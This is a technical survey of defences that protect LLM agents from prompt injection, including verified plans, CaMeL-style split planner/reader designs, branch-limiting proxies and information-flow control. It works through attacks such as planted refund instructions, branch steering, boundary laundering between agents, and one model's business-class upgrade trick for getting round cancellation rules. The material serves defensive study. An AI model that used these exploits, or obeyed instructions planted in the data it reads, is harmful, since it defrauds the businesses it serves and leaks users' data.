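Soteria raises the cost of conversations because it plans again at every turn. The average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 without protection to $0.80 with Opus, and from about $0.03 to $0.125 with GPT-5.4-mini. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

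### Where the guarantee can fail

A correct proof protects the customer only if the formal rules cover what matters, the contracts describe the tools accurately, the agent follows the plan, and the verifier finishes.

The airline specifications show how a rule can lose part of its meaning when it is written as a formula. The policy allows a cancellation if the customer's insurance covers the reason for it, but the formula requires only that the customer has insurance. A plan that cancels for an insured customer who has changed their mind can therefore pass both the proof and the monitor. The policy also sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both situations. No formula covers the customer's explicit yes, because the rules deal with tool calls and the customer answers in conversation.

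The listed rules also do not exclude the upgrade to business class that GPT-5.4-mini used to get around the cancellation conditions. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that no flight has been flown and then cancel. This would satisfy both cancellation rules because the second lookup shows business class. Preventing it would require another rule about why the reservation is in business class.

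In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer gives a simpler example of the same problem. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The formal goal is that neither file exists afterwards, so a plan that deletes every text file achieves it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a clause specifying what must stay the same. He adds one to the deletion tool's contract, requiring that files outside the given pattern remain unchanged. The goal also needs one, requiring that every other file survive, or deleting all the text files would still satisfy it.

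He and colleagues rely on people to find such gaps by reviewing each clause. Leaving the job to a language model would be riskier. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its syntax was valid 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning, compared with 34.2% for the best specially trained model. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but a formula can still look correct and pass every automatic check while stating a different rule from the one its author intended.

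A tool contract can be wrong even if all the rules are right. Suppose the tool that computes a booking's age compares two times from different time zones and returns 20 hours for a booking that is 26 hours old. The proof is still valid, but the agent makes a cancellation that the booking's age doesn't justify. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they don't match. This would catch a cancellation tool that returns a reservation still marked as active. It wouldn't catch the error in the booking's age, because a booking can be 20 hours old. The comparison also happens after the call, so any side effect has already occurred.

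The agent may also depart from the plan. In one run that He and colleagues describe, the model looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it, skipping the flown check. In Soteria's strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point, and only fully verified plans can run. In the more flexible mode, the model sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but can choose other tools, and the monitor blocks only calls that break a contract or a rule. If the customer also asks about reservation RES456, the flexible mode allows the extra lookup and the strict mode blocks it. But an advance review is less informative in the flexible mode, because the agent can take actions the reviewer never saw in the plan, as long as they break no contract or rule.

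The verifier may fail to reach an answer. Dafny can handle only some kinds of formula, and He and colleagues limit it to ten seconds per state. If the last retry still yields no complete proof, Soteria uses the plan with the most verified properties, warns the agent about the unproved rules and relies on the monitor. For a rule such as the one on flown flights, the monitor can intervene before the cancellation. A rule about later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, is harder to enforce because the monitor detects a violation only at the end of the task.

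### Rules that the user confirms

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to everyday planning, such as arranging a week's appointments or cooking several dishes at once. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts rules from the user's request. It translates the rules into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time in which G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". The system then translates the rules back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm or correct them. A model checker compares the plan with the confirmed rules and reports any violations, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts at the plan.

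The user can also set how strict each rule is. A plan that breaks a strict rule fails, while breaking a softer rule only produces a warning. The system checks only a sample of the soft rules each time, and the less strict a rule is, the less likely it is to be included. Soft rules suit a preference, such as exercising in the morning, but a rule about refunds would have to stay at full strictness.

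VeriPlan's plans are linear, as He and colleagues point out, so they can't respond to what the agent finds. Take the sequence "look up the reservation, check for flown flights, compute the hours, cancel". It satisfies the temporal rule ¬cancel U check, which forbids cancelling before the check. But it cancels the reservation regardless of what the check returns. Soteria's rule also requires the check to return true, and only a branching plan can ensure that. VeriPlan also doesn't enforce the rules during execution.

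One template Lee and colleagues use to translate rules shows why confirming a rule in ordinary language is not enough. It translates "don't cook the meatballs until you have mixed the ingredients" as G(¬brown U mix). The G makes the condition apply at every moment, including after the mixing. If "mix" is true only while the cook is mixing, the formula rejects a recipe that mixes once and then browns the meatballs. The correct formula is ¬brown U mix, without the G. A user who reads the rule in English would not see the error.

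In a study, 12 participants rated the full system higher than a plain language model for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but found it no easier to use. These ratings reflect the participants' impressions and don't measure how many plans were correct. When Lee and colleagues removed the step for confirming and correcting rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their requirements. People can evidently spot some bad translations of their requirements, though we can't tell from the study how many they missed.

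Newer models are better at judging whether a plan matches its intended behaviour. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans from ordinary language into formal models and temporal rules. On a simplified set of planning problems, the resulting checks achieved an F1 score of 96.3%, which combines the share of positive verdicts that were right with the share of actual positives that the system found. However, Dantas and colleagues note that the semantic correctness of the formal models remains unverified. The high score means that the verdicts were usually right on those problems, which is weaker than a proof about the plan the agent will carry out. Soteria avoids this particular translation by having the planner write in the formal language from the start, so Dafny checks the same plan that the agent receives.

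## Fixing the tool calls before untrusted content is read

A proof that a plan obeys the airline's rules is of little use if someone can plant a remark in the booking record that makes the agent follow a different plan. To prevent this, developers can have the agent commit to its tool calls before it reads anything an outsider might have written. The software around the agent must then prevent that text from adding calls.

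In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle behind such designs, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so they describe six designs that restrict what an agent can do in exchange for stronger protection.

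### Two kinds of integrity

Control-flow integrity, a term from computer security, concerns which actions an agent can take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines it in terms of a control-flow plan, a program written in advance that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the results that come back. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a control-flow plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. A tool result may decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a branch.

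Data-flow integrity concerns the values that pass through the plan. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) define it as the guarantee that untrusted data cannot set the security-critical arguments of the agent's tool calls or influence which branch of the plan the agent takes.

An example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues shows the difference between control-flow and data-flow integrity. A user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, and the assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email. An attacker who has written an instruction into a calendar entry can't make the assistant send a second email or change the recipient, so the assistant has control-flow integrity. But the attacker can change the body of the email, so the assistant lacks data-flow integrity. A false schedule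 may only be a nuisance. If the planned call were a bank transfer and the account number came from an invoice, though, someone who forged the invoice could choose where the money goes.

### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea into a system that runs programs. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

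CaMeL handles a request as follows:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python and never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result in a variable.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second language model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader's answer goes into another variable, in a format that the program specifies.
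4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against security policies, which are short functions that people write for the tools. If a policy forbids the call, the interpreter can block it or, as TechSpot explains, ask the user to confirm.

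For RES123, the planner might write the following program, which leaves out the customer's confirmation to save space:

```
resv = get_reservation("RES123")
if has_flown(resv):
    transfer_to_human()
else:
    covered = reader("Does the insurance cover the reason in these remarks?",
                     resv.insurance, resv.remarks, answer="yes or no")
    if (hours_since_booking(resv) <= 24 or resv.airline_cancelled
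            or resv.cabin == "business" or covered == "yes"):
        cancel(resv.id)
        refund(resv.id, resv.price)
    else:
        decline()
```

If the remarks contain the planted instruction to refund $1,000, that instruction can't change the program, because the planner has finished before the interpreter opens the record. Only the reader sees the remarks, and though they may mislead it, it can only answer yes or no. The refund amount comes from the price field, so the instruction can't change that either.

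Narrow answers also help in larger tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices among many files and send the information to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants instructions in a file can at most get that file treated as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a fake invoice.

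CaMeL's policies add some protection for the data. For example, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that stops the agent from emailing a confidential document to someone who isn't authorised to read it, even if the address came from planted text. The airline could likewise require that every refund amount come from its own booking record. Soteria proves that a similar rule holds before the run, while CaMeL checks the labels during it. Either way, people have to write the rules. Foerster and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, know of no automatic way to derive its policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies.

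The main test of CaMeL in 2025 was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals for attackers who plant instructions in tool results. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The figure is rough because their citation for it names a different paper, and CaMeL's designers published a later version of their work in March 2026. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering the available tools, marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request after it, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

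### What a fixed program can't do

Some tasks are impossible under this design. Foerster and colleagues single out those in which the untrusted data specifies the actions to take. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a letter requests, for example, the planner would have to read the letter to write the program, which would expose the planner to untrusted content.

In other tasks, the planner could have planned for the necessary step but didn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks their CaMeL agents failed fell into a broader group, where the program was too rigid to handle what the tools returned. In some of these, the need for another call became clear only after a result came back, and an ordinary agent would have made that call. In others, the requested data was unavailable and the agent received data for a different machine or period instead. The program had no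 check for this substitution, so it continued as if the data were correct.

The planner also needs to know the format of every result in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a reservation record and find the price, but CaMeL's planner has to write `resv.price` without seeing one. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the return formats to all the tool descriptions, which developers need to do only once for each set of tools.

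CaMeL assumes that the user's request is benign. Tallam and Miller object that attackers can use phishing to get a harmful prompt into the request. The assumption is even less suitable for an airline, because the customer who writes the request stands to gain from a wrongful refund. If the customer asks to upgrade to business class and then cancel, the planner can write that program, and control-flow integrity will make the agent follow it.

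Information can also leak without a forbidden call. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless request a number of times equal to a secret value. Anyone who can read the access log can count the requests and learn the secret.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL seems least suited to computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. A planner that can't see the screen doesn't know which windows are open, and a call such as "click at these coordinates" could close a notice or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues built CaMeL-NOVA, published in January 2026, to find out whether a planner could still plan the whole run in advance.

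The planner writes one program that covers every screen state it can anticipate. The program repeatedly has the reader describe the screen, has a model compare the description with an expected state, and then acts. The comparison returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, which determines which branch runs next. For a request to browse a database of natural products, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote separate branches for starting on a website, on the desktop or on an empty browser page, and a fallback for anything else. The planner's standing prompt includes instructions for common routines, such as dealing with cookie notices or failed clicks.

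Plans for these tasks are much larger than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, basic CaMeL | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the nodes in a plan are fallbacks that a given run doesn't use. Because branches can rejoin, a reviewer reads the program's 213 lines rather than every path through them. It is unclear whether people can do this reliably.

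In the AgentDojo plans, 79.4% of branch conditions depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter, compared with 9.4% in CaMeL-NOVA's plans. The rest of CaMeL-NOVA's conditions depend on what the screen shows or on whether an earlier action worked.

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Three models first attempted the benchmark alone, with at most 15 steps per task. Foerster and colleagues then gave CaMeL-NOVA the tasks each model had solved, with that same model serving as the reader. They count a task as solved in five attempts if any of the five succeeds.

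| Reader | Tasks it had solved alone | Solved in one attempt | Solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The claim that CaMeL-NOVA keeps "up to 57%" of a frontier model's performance refers to the last figure, the five-attempt score. A single attempt kept about half as much. The five-attempt score assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked, and an agent that sends refunds can't make five attempts and keep the best. The step limit also held Claude back. Working alone, it solved 37.7% of the benchmark under this limit, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps. But Claude might not have solved all 109 tasks again on a second try, so measuring CaMeL-NOVA against a perfect score on them is somewhat harsh.

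Foerster and colleagues also report a 19% improvement for small open-source models. This figure compares the best of three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA, using UI-TARS as the reader, with one attempt by UI-TARS alone. In single attempts at the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51 and UI-TARS alone solved 60, so the protection reduced performance a little here too.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of reader. On the 60 tasks in the first row, the three readers differed little, solving 65.0%, 66.7% and 68.3% in five attempts. When nine planners attempted the same 17 tasks with UI-TARS as the reader, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts, while the weakest planners solved 4. An agent that has to write its plan before seeing anything depends heavily on how well the planner can anticipate what might happen.

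Planning once uses fairly few tokens. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many as an unprotected agent. The figure was 29.6 times for a version of Fides, a related system that plans one step at a time and gives the planner the whole history at each step.

### False data and approved branches

An attacker may not need to add a branch to a program that has 40. Foerster and colleagues use the term branch steering for attacks in which false data makes the agent take a harmful branch that was already in the plan. For example, an attacker might make an advertisement look like a cookie notice. The program includes a step for closing cookie notices, so when the reader mistakes the advertisement for one, the agent follows its plan, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

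In the cancellation program, someone could write a remark that misleads the reader into concluding that the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. The agent would then cancel and refund the booking, even though the policy doesn't allow it. A reviewer who approved the program also approved that branch, assuming the agent would take it only when the insurance really covers the reason.

Control-flow integrity still limits the damage, because a false answer from the reader can't make the agent use a tool that the plan doesn't call. One false answer during a routine step is enough to redirect the agent to another website. To move money, an attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in at the right moment, and at least two false answers that agree with each other, such as who the recipient is and which button confirms the payment. But clicks are harder to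 limit than tool calls with fixed meanings, because a planned click can have an unplanned effect.

This is also why Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies. A policy can state who may receive an email, but a click has no recipient, and its meaning depends on what is on the screen. Instead, they tried having other models check the reader's answers. One check used the page's underlying structure and caught 6 of 10 attacks, but raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. Another, which also used the screenshot, was tested on more advanced attacks. It caught 5 of 10 and raised 3 false alarms. The samples are small, but neither check comes close to guaranteeing that an attack will be caught.

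### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues, who include several of CaMeL-NOVA's designers, built COBRA (October 2026) to deal with branch steering. COBRA limits what the agent can do on each branch rather than trying to judge whether each observation is true.

The planner writes the program from the user's request and from approved descriptions of websites and tools. Ordinary software then extracts the branches, and the planner model limits which sites the agent may contact, which tools it may use, and which values it may send in each branch. If the task needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the run begins.

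During the run, the reader must return each observation in a declared format, such as a date or a price, or report that it can't see the information. Ordinary software evaluates the guards and activates the limits for the branch. Two proxies, programs between the agent and the outside world, check every outgoing web request and every Model Context Protocol tool call against the active limits. The proxies don't need to interpret a click, because they inspect the request it produces. Limits accumulate as the agent enters nested branches, and a branch's permissions expire when the agent leaves it.

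Suppose the airline agent handled RES123 by clicking through the airline's website. The refund branch could permit only one request to the refund page, for RES123 and for no more than the price paid. A deceptive page could still confuse the reader, but the proxy would stop a refund for another booking or a payment to another site.

To test this, the researchers built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and medication doses. Some tasks appear in several versions, which gives 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones. In the 74 cases that agents without COBRA's design can attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a ReAct agent and 89.5% against an agent with a separate planner and reader but no limits on its branches. No attack succeeded against COBRA in the 199 cases. On harmless tasks, COBRA kept 97% of the planner-and-reader agent's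 performance, and it wrongly blocked an action in 4 of the 138 cases.

STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful when the harmful action violates the limits active at that moment. The zero is therefore good evidence that COBRA enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that the planner chooses the right ones. COBRA's guarantee is also narrower than the researchers' definition of data-flow integrity, because a value supplied by an attacker can still select a branch or fill in an argument if it satisfies the limits.

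COBRA's threat model assumes an attacker who knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it, whereas Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan. The model also leaves out offensive text in a permitted comment and compromised servers that do something harmful in response to a normal call, neither of which COBRA can detect. The proxies can't detect emails sent by a desktop program or changes to local files, and they can't check a value that never appears in a request. For example, if a shop's checkout request lists only the items, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement might display a false price.

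COBRA's protection also depends on having an approved list of each website's operations. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, another benchmark of attacks on web agents, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded under this restriction because they used a forbidden operation on a permitted site. With the lists, COBRA blocked all 19. Few websites may want to publish such lists, and when the researchers generated them automatically, the lists contained every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 tasks.

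Zingrillo and colleagues also measure more clearly how many fewer tasks a model solves when it plans without seeing the screen. They gave the same 361 screen tasks to models working alone and to COBRA with the same model as planner and reader, allowing up to five attempts per task in each case. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 184 tasks alone and 140 within COBRA, or 76% as many. Kimi K2.5 solved 152 alone and 92 within COBRA, or 61% as many. To reduce the number of attempts, the researchers had the planner write five plans and merge them into one. Of 55 tasks that had needed two to five attempts, the merged plan solved 27 on the first attempt, but it also has more branches for a reviewer to check.

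Developers can set limits on individual arguments as well as on branches. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that a value should have authority only for the purpose someone has approved it for. A log of a failed software test may supply the name of the file to repair, but it must not determine which tool is used, mark the change as approved or trigger another attempt. The system also tracks what influenced a value, not just where its text came from. If untrusted text causes the agent to pick "delete" from a trusted list of operations, the choice counts as untrusted even though the word came from the list. The system safely completed 231 of 400 runs on programming tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no call in the 400 runs that exceeded its authority.

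### When one agent instructs another

Many companies divide work among several agents, with one coordinating the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system may lack control-flow integrity even if every agent runs CaMeL.

They tested three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2: a coordinator, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked for the job applicants to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the information to an outside address as well. The attack didn't change the programs that the coordinator and the database agent ran. But the coordinator's program put the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent, whose planner trusted the whole request. The planner wrote a program with an extra step, and the notification agent emailed the applicants'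 details to the attacker.

Each agent had followed the program its own planner wrote from its own instructions. The failure occurred because the coordinator's untrusted data became the notification agent's trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that when two or more agents form a tree and call the agents below them as tools, the system lacks control-flow integrity unless its designers restrict how the agents communicate. The proof assumes that users can request any tool and can have an agent pass one tool's result to another. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted results has another agent below it, some request will make it put a result into that agent's instructions. If it has an agent above it, some request will make that agent call it, receive the result, and call it again with instructions that contain the result. Either way,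 untrusted data reaches a planner.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL (October 2026), splits each call to another agent into two channels. One carries a written instruction that the receiving planner reads, and the other carries data in named variables that the planner can refer to but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and it keeps the labels on data that moves between agents.

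Suppose the airline agent hands refunds to a payments agent. In the unsafe version, it sends "Refund this customer", followed by the text of the booking record, including the remarks. The payments agent's planner would then read the remarks as part of its instructions. In the safe version, the airline agent sends the instruction "Refund the given amount for the given booking" and passes the amount and booking number separately, so the planner never receives the remarks.

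Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering caused every successful attack on the separately protected agents. However, it was rare in this test, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. The benchmark's fixed attacks are evidently too weak to challenge some newer models, so these zero success rates don't prove that a determined attacker would fail.

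Separating the channels lowers success rates much less than fixing the program in advance does. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the average success rate by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two reductions averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points, respectively.

The proof that multi-CaMeL restores control-flow integrity applies only to trees of agents and assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency on a tool result, but the current interpreter can miss some. For example, a program might set a variable to "urgent" or "normal" depending on a remark in a tool result. The planner wrote both words, but the remark determines which one the program uses. The interpreter may then treat the variable as trusted and allow it into an instruction. The researchers also tested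 multi-CaMeL without data policies, so untrusted results could still influence which approved branches the agents took.

### What a reviewer can infer from a fixed program

A reviewer who reads the cancellation program and knows that the interpreter enforces it can be sure that the agent won't send an email, change a flight or upgrade the cabin, because the program contains no such calls. The agent will cancel at most one booking, RES123, and request a refund only after the cancellation call, for the price in the record. No remark can change this, so the reviewer doesn't need to imagine every trick an attacker might try.

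These conclusions hold only if the tools have narrow, known effects. If a program calls another agent, the reviewer has to check whether the instruction it sends includes any text from earlier results. If it does, the other agent may take steps that appear nowhere in the program. If a program clicks on whatever the reader identifies as the right button, the reviewer knows that the agent will click but not what the click will do.

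The reviewer can't infer that the agent will take the right branch. A formal proof wouldn't show this either, because it would assume the reader's answer about the insurance is correct. To see what a false answer could do, the reviewer can trace each guard back to its source and check who can write to that source.

In this program, four of the five facts come from the airline's own records, and only the insurance question depends on the remarks. The insurance answer matters only if the customer hasn't flown and none of the other three grounds applies, which leaves 2 of the 32 cases. A false "yes" in one leads to a wrongful refund of the ticket price, and a false "no" in the other denies the customer a cancellation they were entitled to. The airline might accept that risk, or have an employee check the insurance. If the program also relied on the remarks for whether the customer has flown,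 false data could change the outcome in all 32 cases, even though the cancellation and refund calls would look the same.

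## Interleaved planning: choosing steps after looking

An agent that uses interleaved planning chooses or revises its next steps after each observation, so it can add a step when a result requires one. A CaMeL program can run only the steps its planner wrote. A ReAct agent uses interleaved planning throughout a run. Other agents start with a plan but leave parts of it open, and the value of reviewing the plan in advance depends on which parts are open.

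### Values, repairs and new steps

The agent can fill in a value during the run, such as the refund amount for RES123, without weakening the review, as long as the plan specifies where the value comes from or what range it must fall in. If the plan says only "refund a suitable amount", the reviewer has approved a payment of unknown size.

When something fails, a repair changes the plan's steps. Suppose the tool that checks whether any flights have already been flown is down, and the agent works out the answer from the reservation and the flight status instead. The reviewer never saw those two lookups, but the approval of the cancellation still holds, because the lookups only read data and the agent still cancels under the same condition. The approval would not hold if the agent skipped the check instead.

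The review covers much less of the run when the agent adds steps based on what it reads. If the record says the customer has died and the agent decides to write to the executor, nobody has reviewed that message or the reason for sending it. Only limits on the whole run, such as a list of permitted tools, still apply.

### When the task list is in an email

Suppose a user tells an office agent to do the tasks listed in this morning's email. As with a letter that says what to do, no plan written beforehand can contain the steps. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the class of tasks that avoid this problem. A task t is data independent if at least one sequence of tool calls, with its final answer, solves it whatever the data turn out to be:

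⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

Here D is the set of states the data might be in, and ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task in state d. In classical planning terms, a data-independent task has a conformant plan. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the agent can forward them without reading them. Cancelling RES123 is data dependent, but a branching plan can handle it because the policy lists the cases, whereas nobody has such a list for the email.

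Data-dependent tasks are more common in some kinds of work than in others. Costa and colleagues classed 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in AgentDojo as data dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

A reviewer can still set limits before the agent opens the email. Suppose the agent may read email, read the calendar, change the calendar, message colleagues in the company directory, and make one payment of up to $300 to a supplier already on file. With a limit of ten calls in total, it could use these five tools in more than 4.7 million different sequences, not counting differences in the arguments. The reviewer can't read them all, but knows that no more than $300 can leave the account and that no message can go outside the company. This holds even if an attacker wrote the whole email, as long as software outside the model enforces the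 limits.

The limits do not show whether the payment should happen at all. Whoever sets them also needs some idea of what the email is likely to contain. If the email asks the agent to book a flight, for example, the agent has to stop and ask. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend tighter limits that change with each step, so that an agent adding up a total can't use the email tool until the next step. That works for a written plan, but the email task has no steps to attach the limits to until the agent has read the email.

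The reviewer can learn more if the user knows which kinds of task to expect. Costa and colleagues suggest having a separate model choose tasks from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A reviewer could then approve a procedure for each kind of task, and only the choice and order of tasks would depend on the email.

### Planning again after every result

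Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built Fides to let an agent plan step by step without giving untrusted text control of its actions. Like CaMeL, Fides labels data and uses a second model without tools to read untrusted text. Unlike CaMeL, it runs the planner again after each result. For a request to check the three latest emails and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the run can go as follows:

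1. The planner calls the email tool. Fides labels the emails untrusted, stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the second model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner has the second model extract the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
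5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable. Fides checks the call against its security policy before running it.

One policy allows calls with important side effects only when the planner's context (everything it has seen so far) is trusted. Step 3 technically breaks this rule because the answer came from untrusted emails. But a yes or no is a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so developers can write the policy to accept it. An attacker who wrote the email can still get a false meeting added to the calendar.

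The planner can also open a variable and read the full text. After that, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tool calls. This happens in the email task if the planner reads the list itself. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Fides blocks most of these tasks by design.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them, averaged over five runs.

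| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Untrusted results always hidden, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Unlike the agent in the third row, Fides lets its planner question the second model or open a variable. These options helped in office and Slack tasks but not in travel or banking. The tested version did not include the restricted answers in step 2, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help.

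In the attack tests without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against Fides. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The security therefore came from the checks, and hiding the text let the agent finish more tasks with the checks on.

Following the policy doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because of its size and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The context stayed trusted, so Fides allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

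Fides can prompt a person to approve a call that the policy would block, but an email with ten tasks might then require ten approvals. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extended Fides into Prudentia, which also lets the user endorse the email once. Prudentia then treats the email's text as trusted, so the agent can carry out all ten tasks without further approval.

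Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without needing human approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides, 35.5% for an ordinary agent with labels and policy checks, and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every call with an important side effect. With o4-mini, Prudentia and Fides completed similar shares of tasks with human help (73.2% and 75.7%), but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals. No people took part, so the researchers counted the approvals successful runs would have needed and assumed someone would have given them.

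An endorsement covers the email's text, not the calls that the planner derives from it. If the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the agent may carry that out too. Prudentia makes the planner justify opening hidden text and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. But the planner must write this list before reading the email, so it can only guess.

### Judging departures from a plan

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plan and uses a language model to judge departures from it. Before the run, a model converts the user's request and the tool descriptions into a graph of expected calls. Each argument in the graph has one of three kinds of source. The reservation number, RES123, is a fixed value from the request, and the refund amount comes from a named field in an earlier result. The customer's reason for cancelling might be somewhere in a free-text result, so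 the graph can name only the whole result as its source.

During the run, ordinary software compares each proposed call with the graph. The call goes ahead if it matches exactly one expected call whose predecessors have finished and every argument equals the expected value. If it doesn't match, or the software can't determine the expected value, SIEVE computes a score:

S = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × contribution + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

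Each component lies between 0 and 1. The relevance score compares the wording of the request with the agent's justification, the source score rates the reliability of the data behind the call, and risk is a fixed value for each tool. A language model supplies the contribution score by judging whether the user's task needs the call. SIEVE approves the call at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between. It adds approved departures to the graph, which it then uses for later checks.

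The weights make the model's judgment decisive. SIEVE always blocks a call with a contribution score of 0, because the total can't exceed 0.3, and never blocks one with a score of 1, because the total is at least 0.7. The tool's risk matters very little. Transferring money has a risk of 1.0 and reading a file 0.1, but that difference changes the total by only 0.09. A transfer that scores perfectly on everything else gets 0.9 and goes ahead without anyone asking the user.

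Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to infer the right actions from what it finds. Without a defence, 33.1% of the 320 attacks succeeded. With SIEVE, 5.9% succeeded, and the agent completed 97.5% of the harmless tasks. With IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a graph of calls generated in advance, only 2.8% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 42.5% of the harmless tasks.

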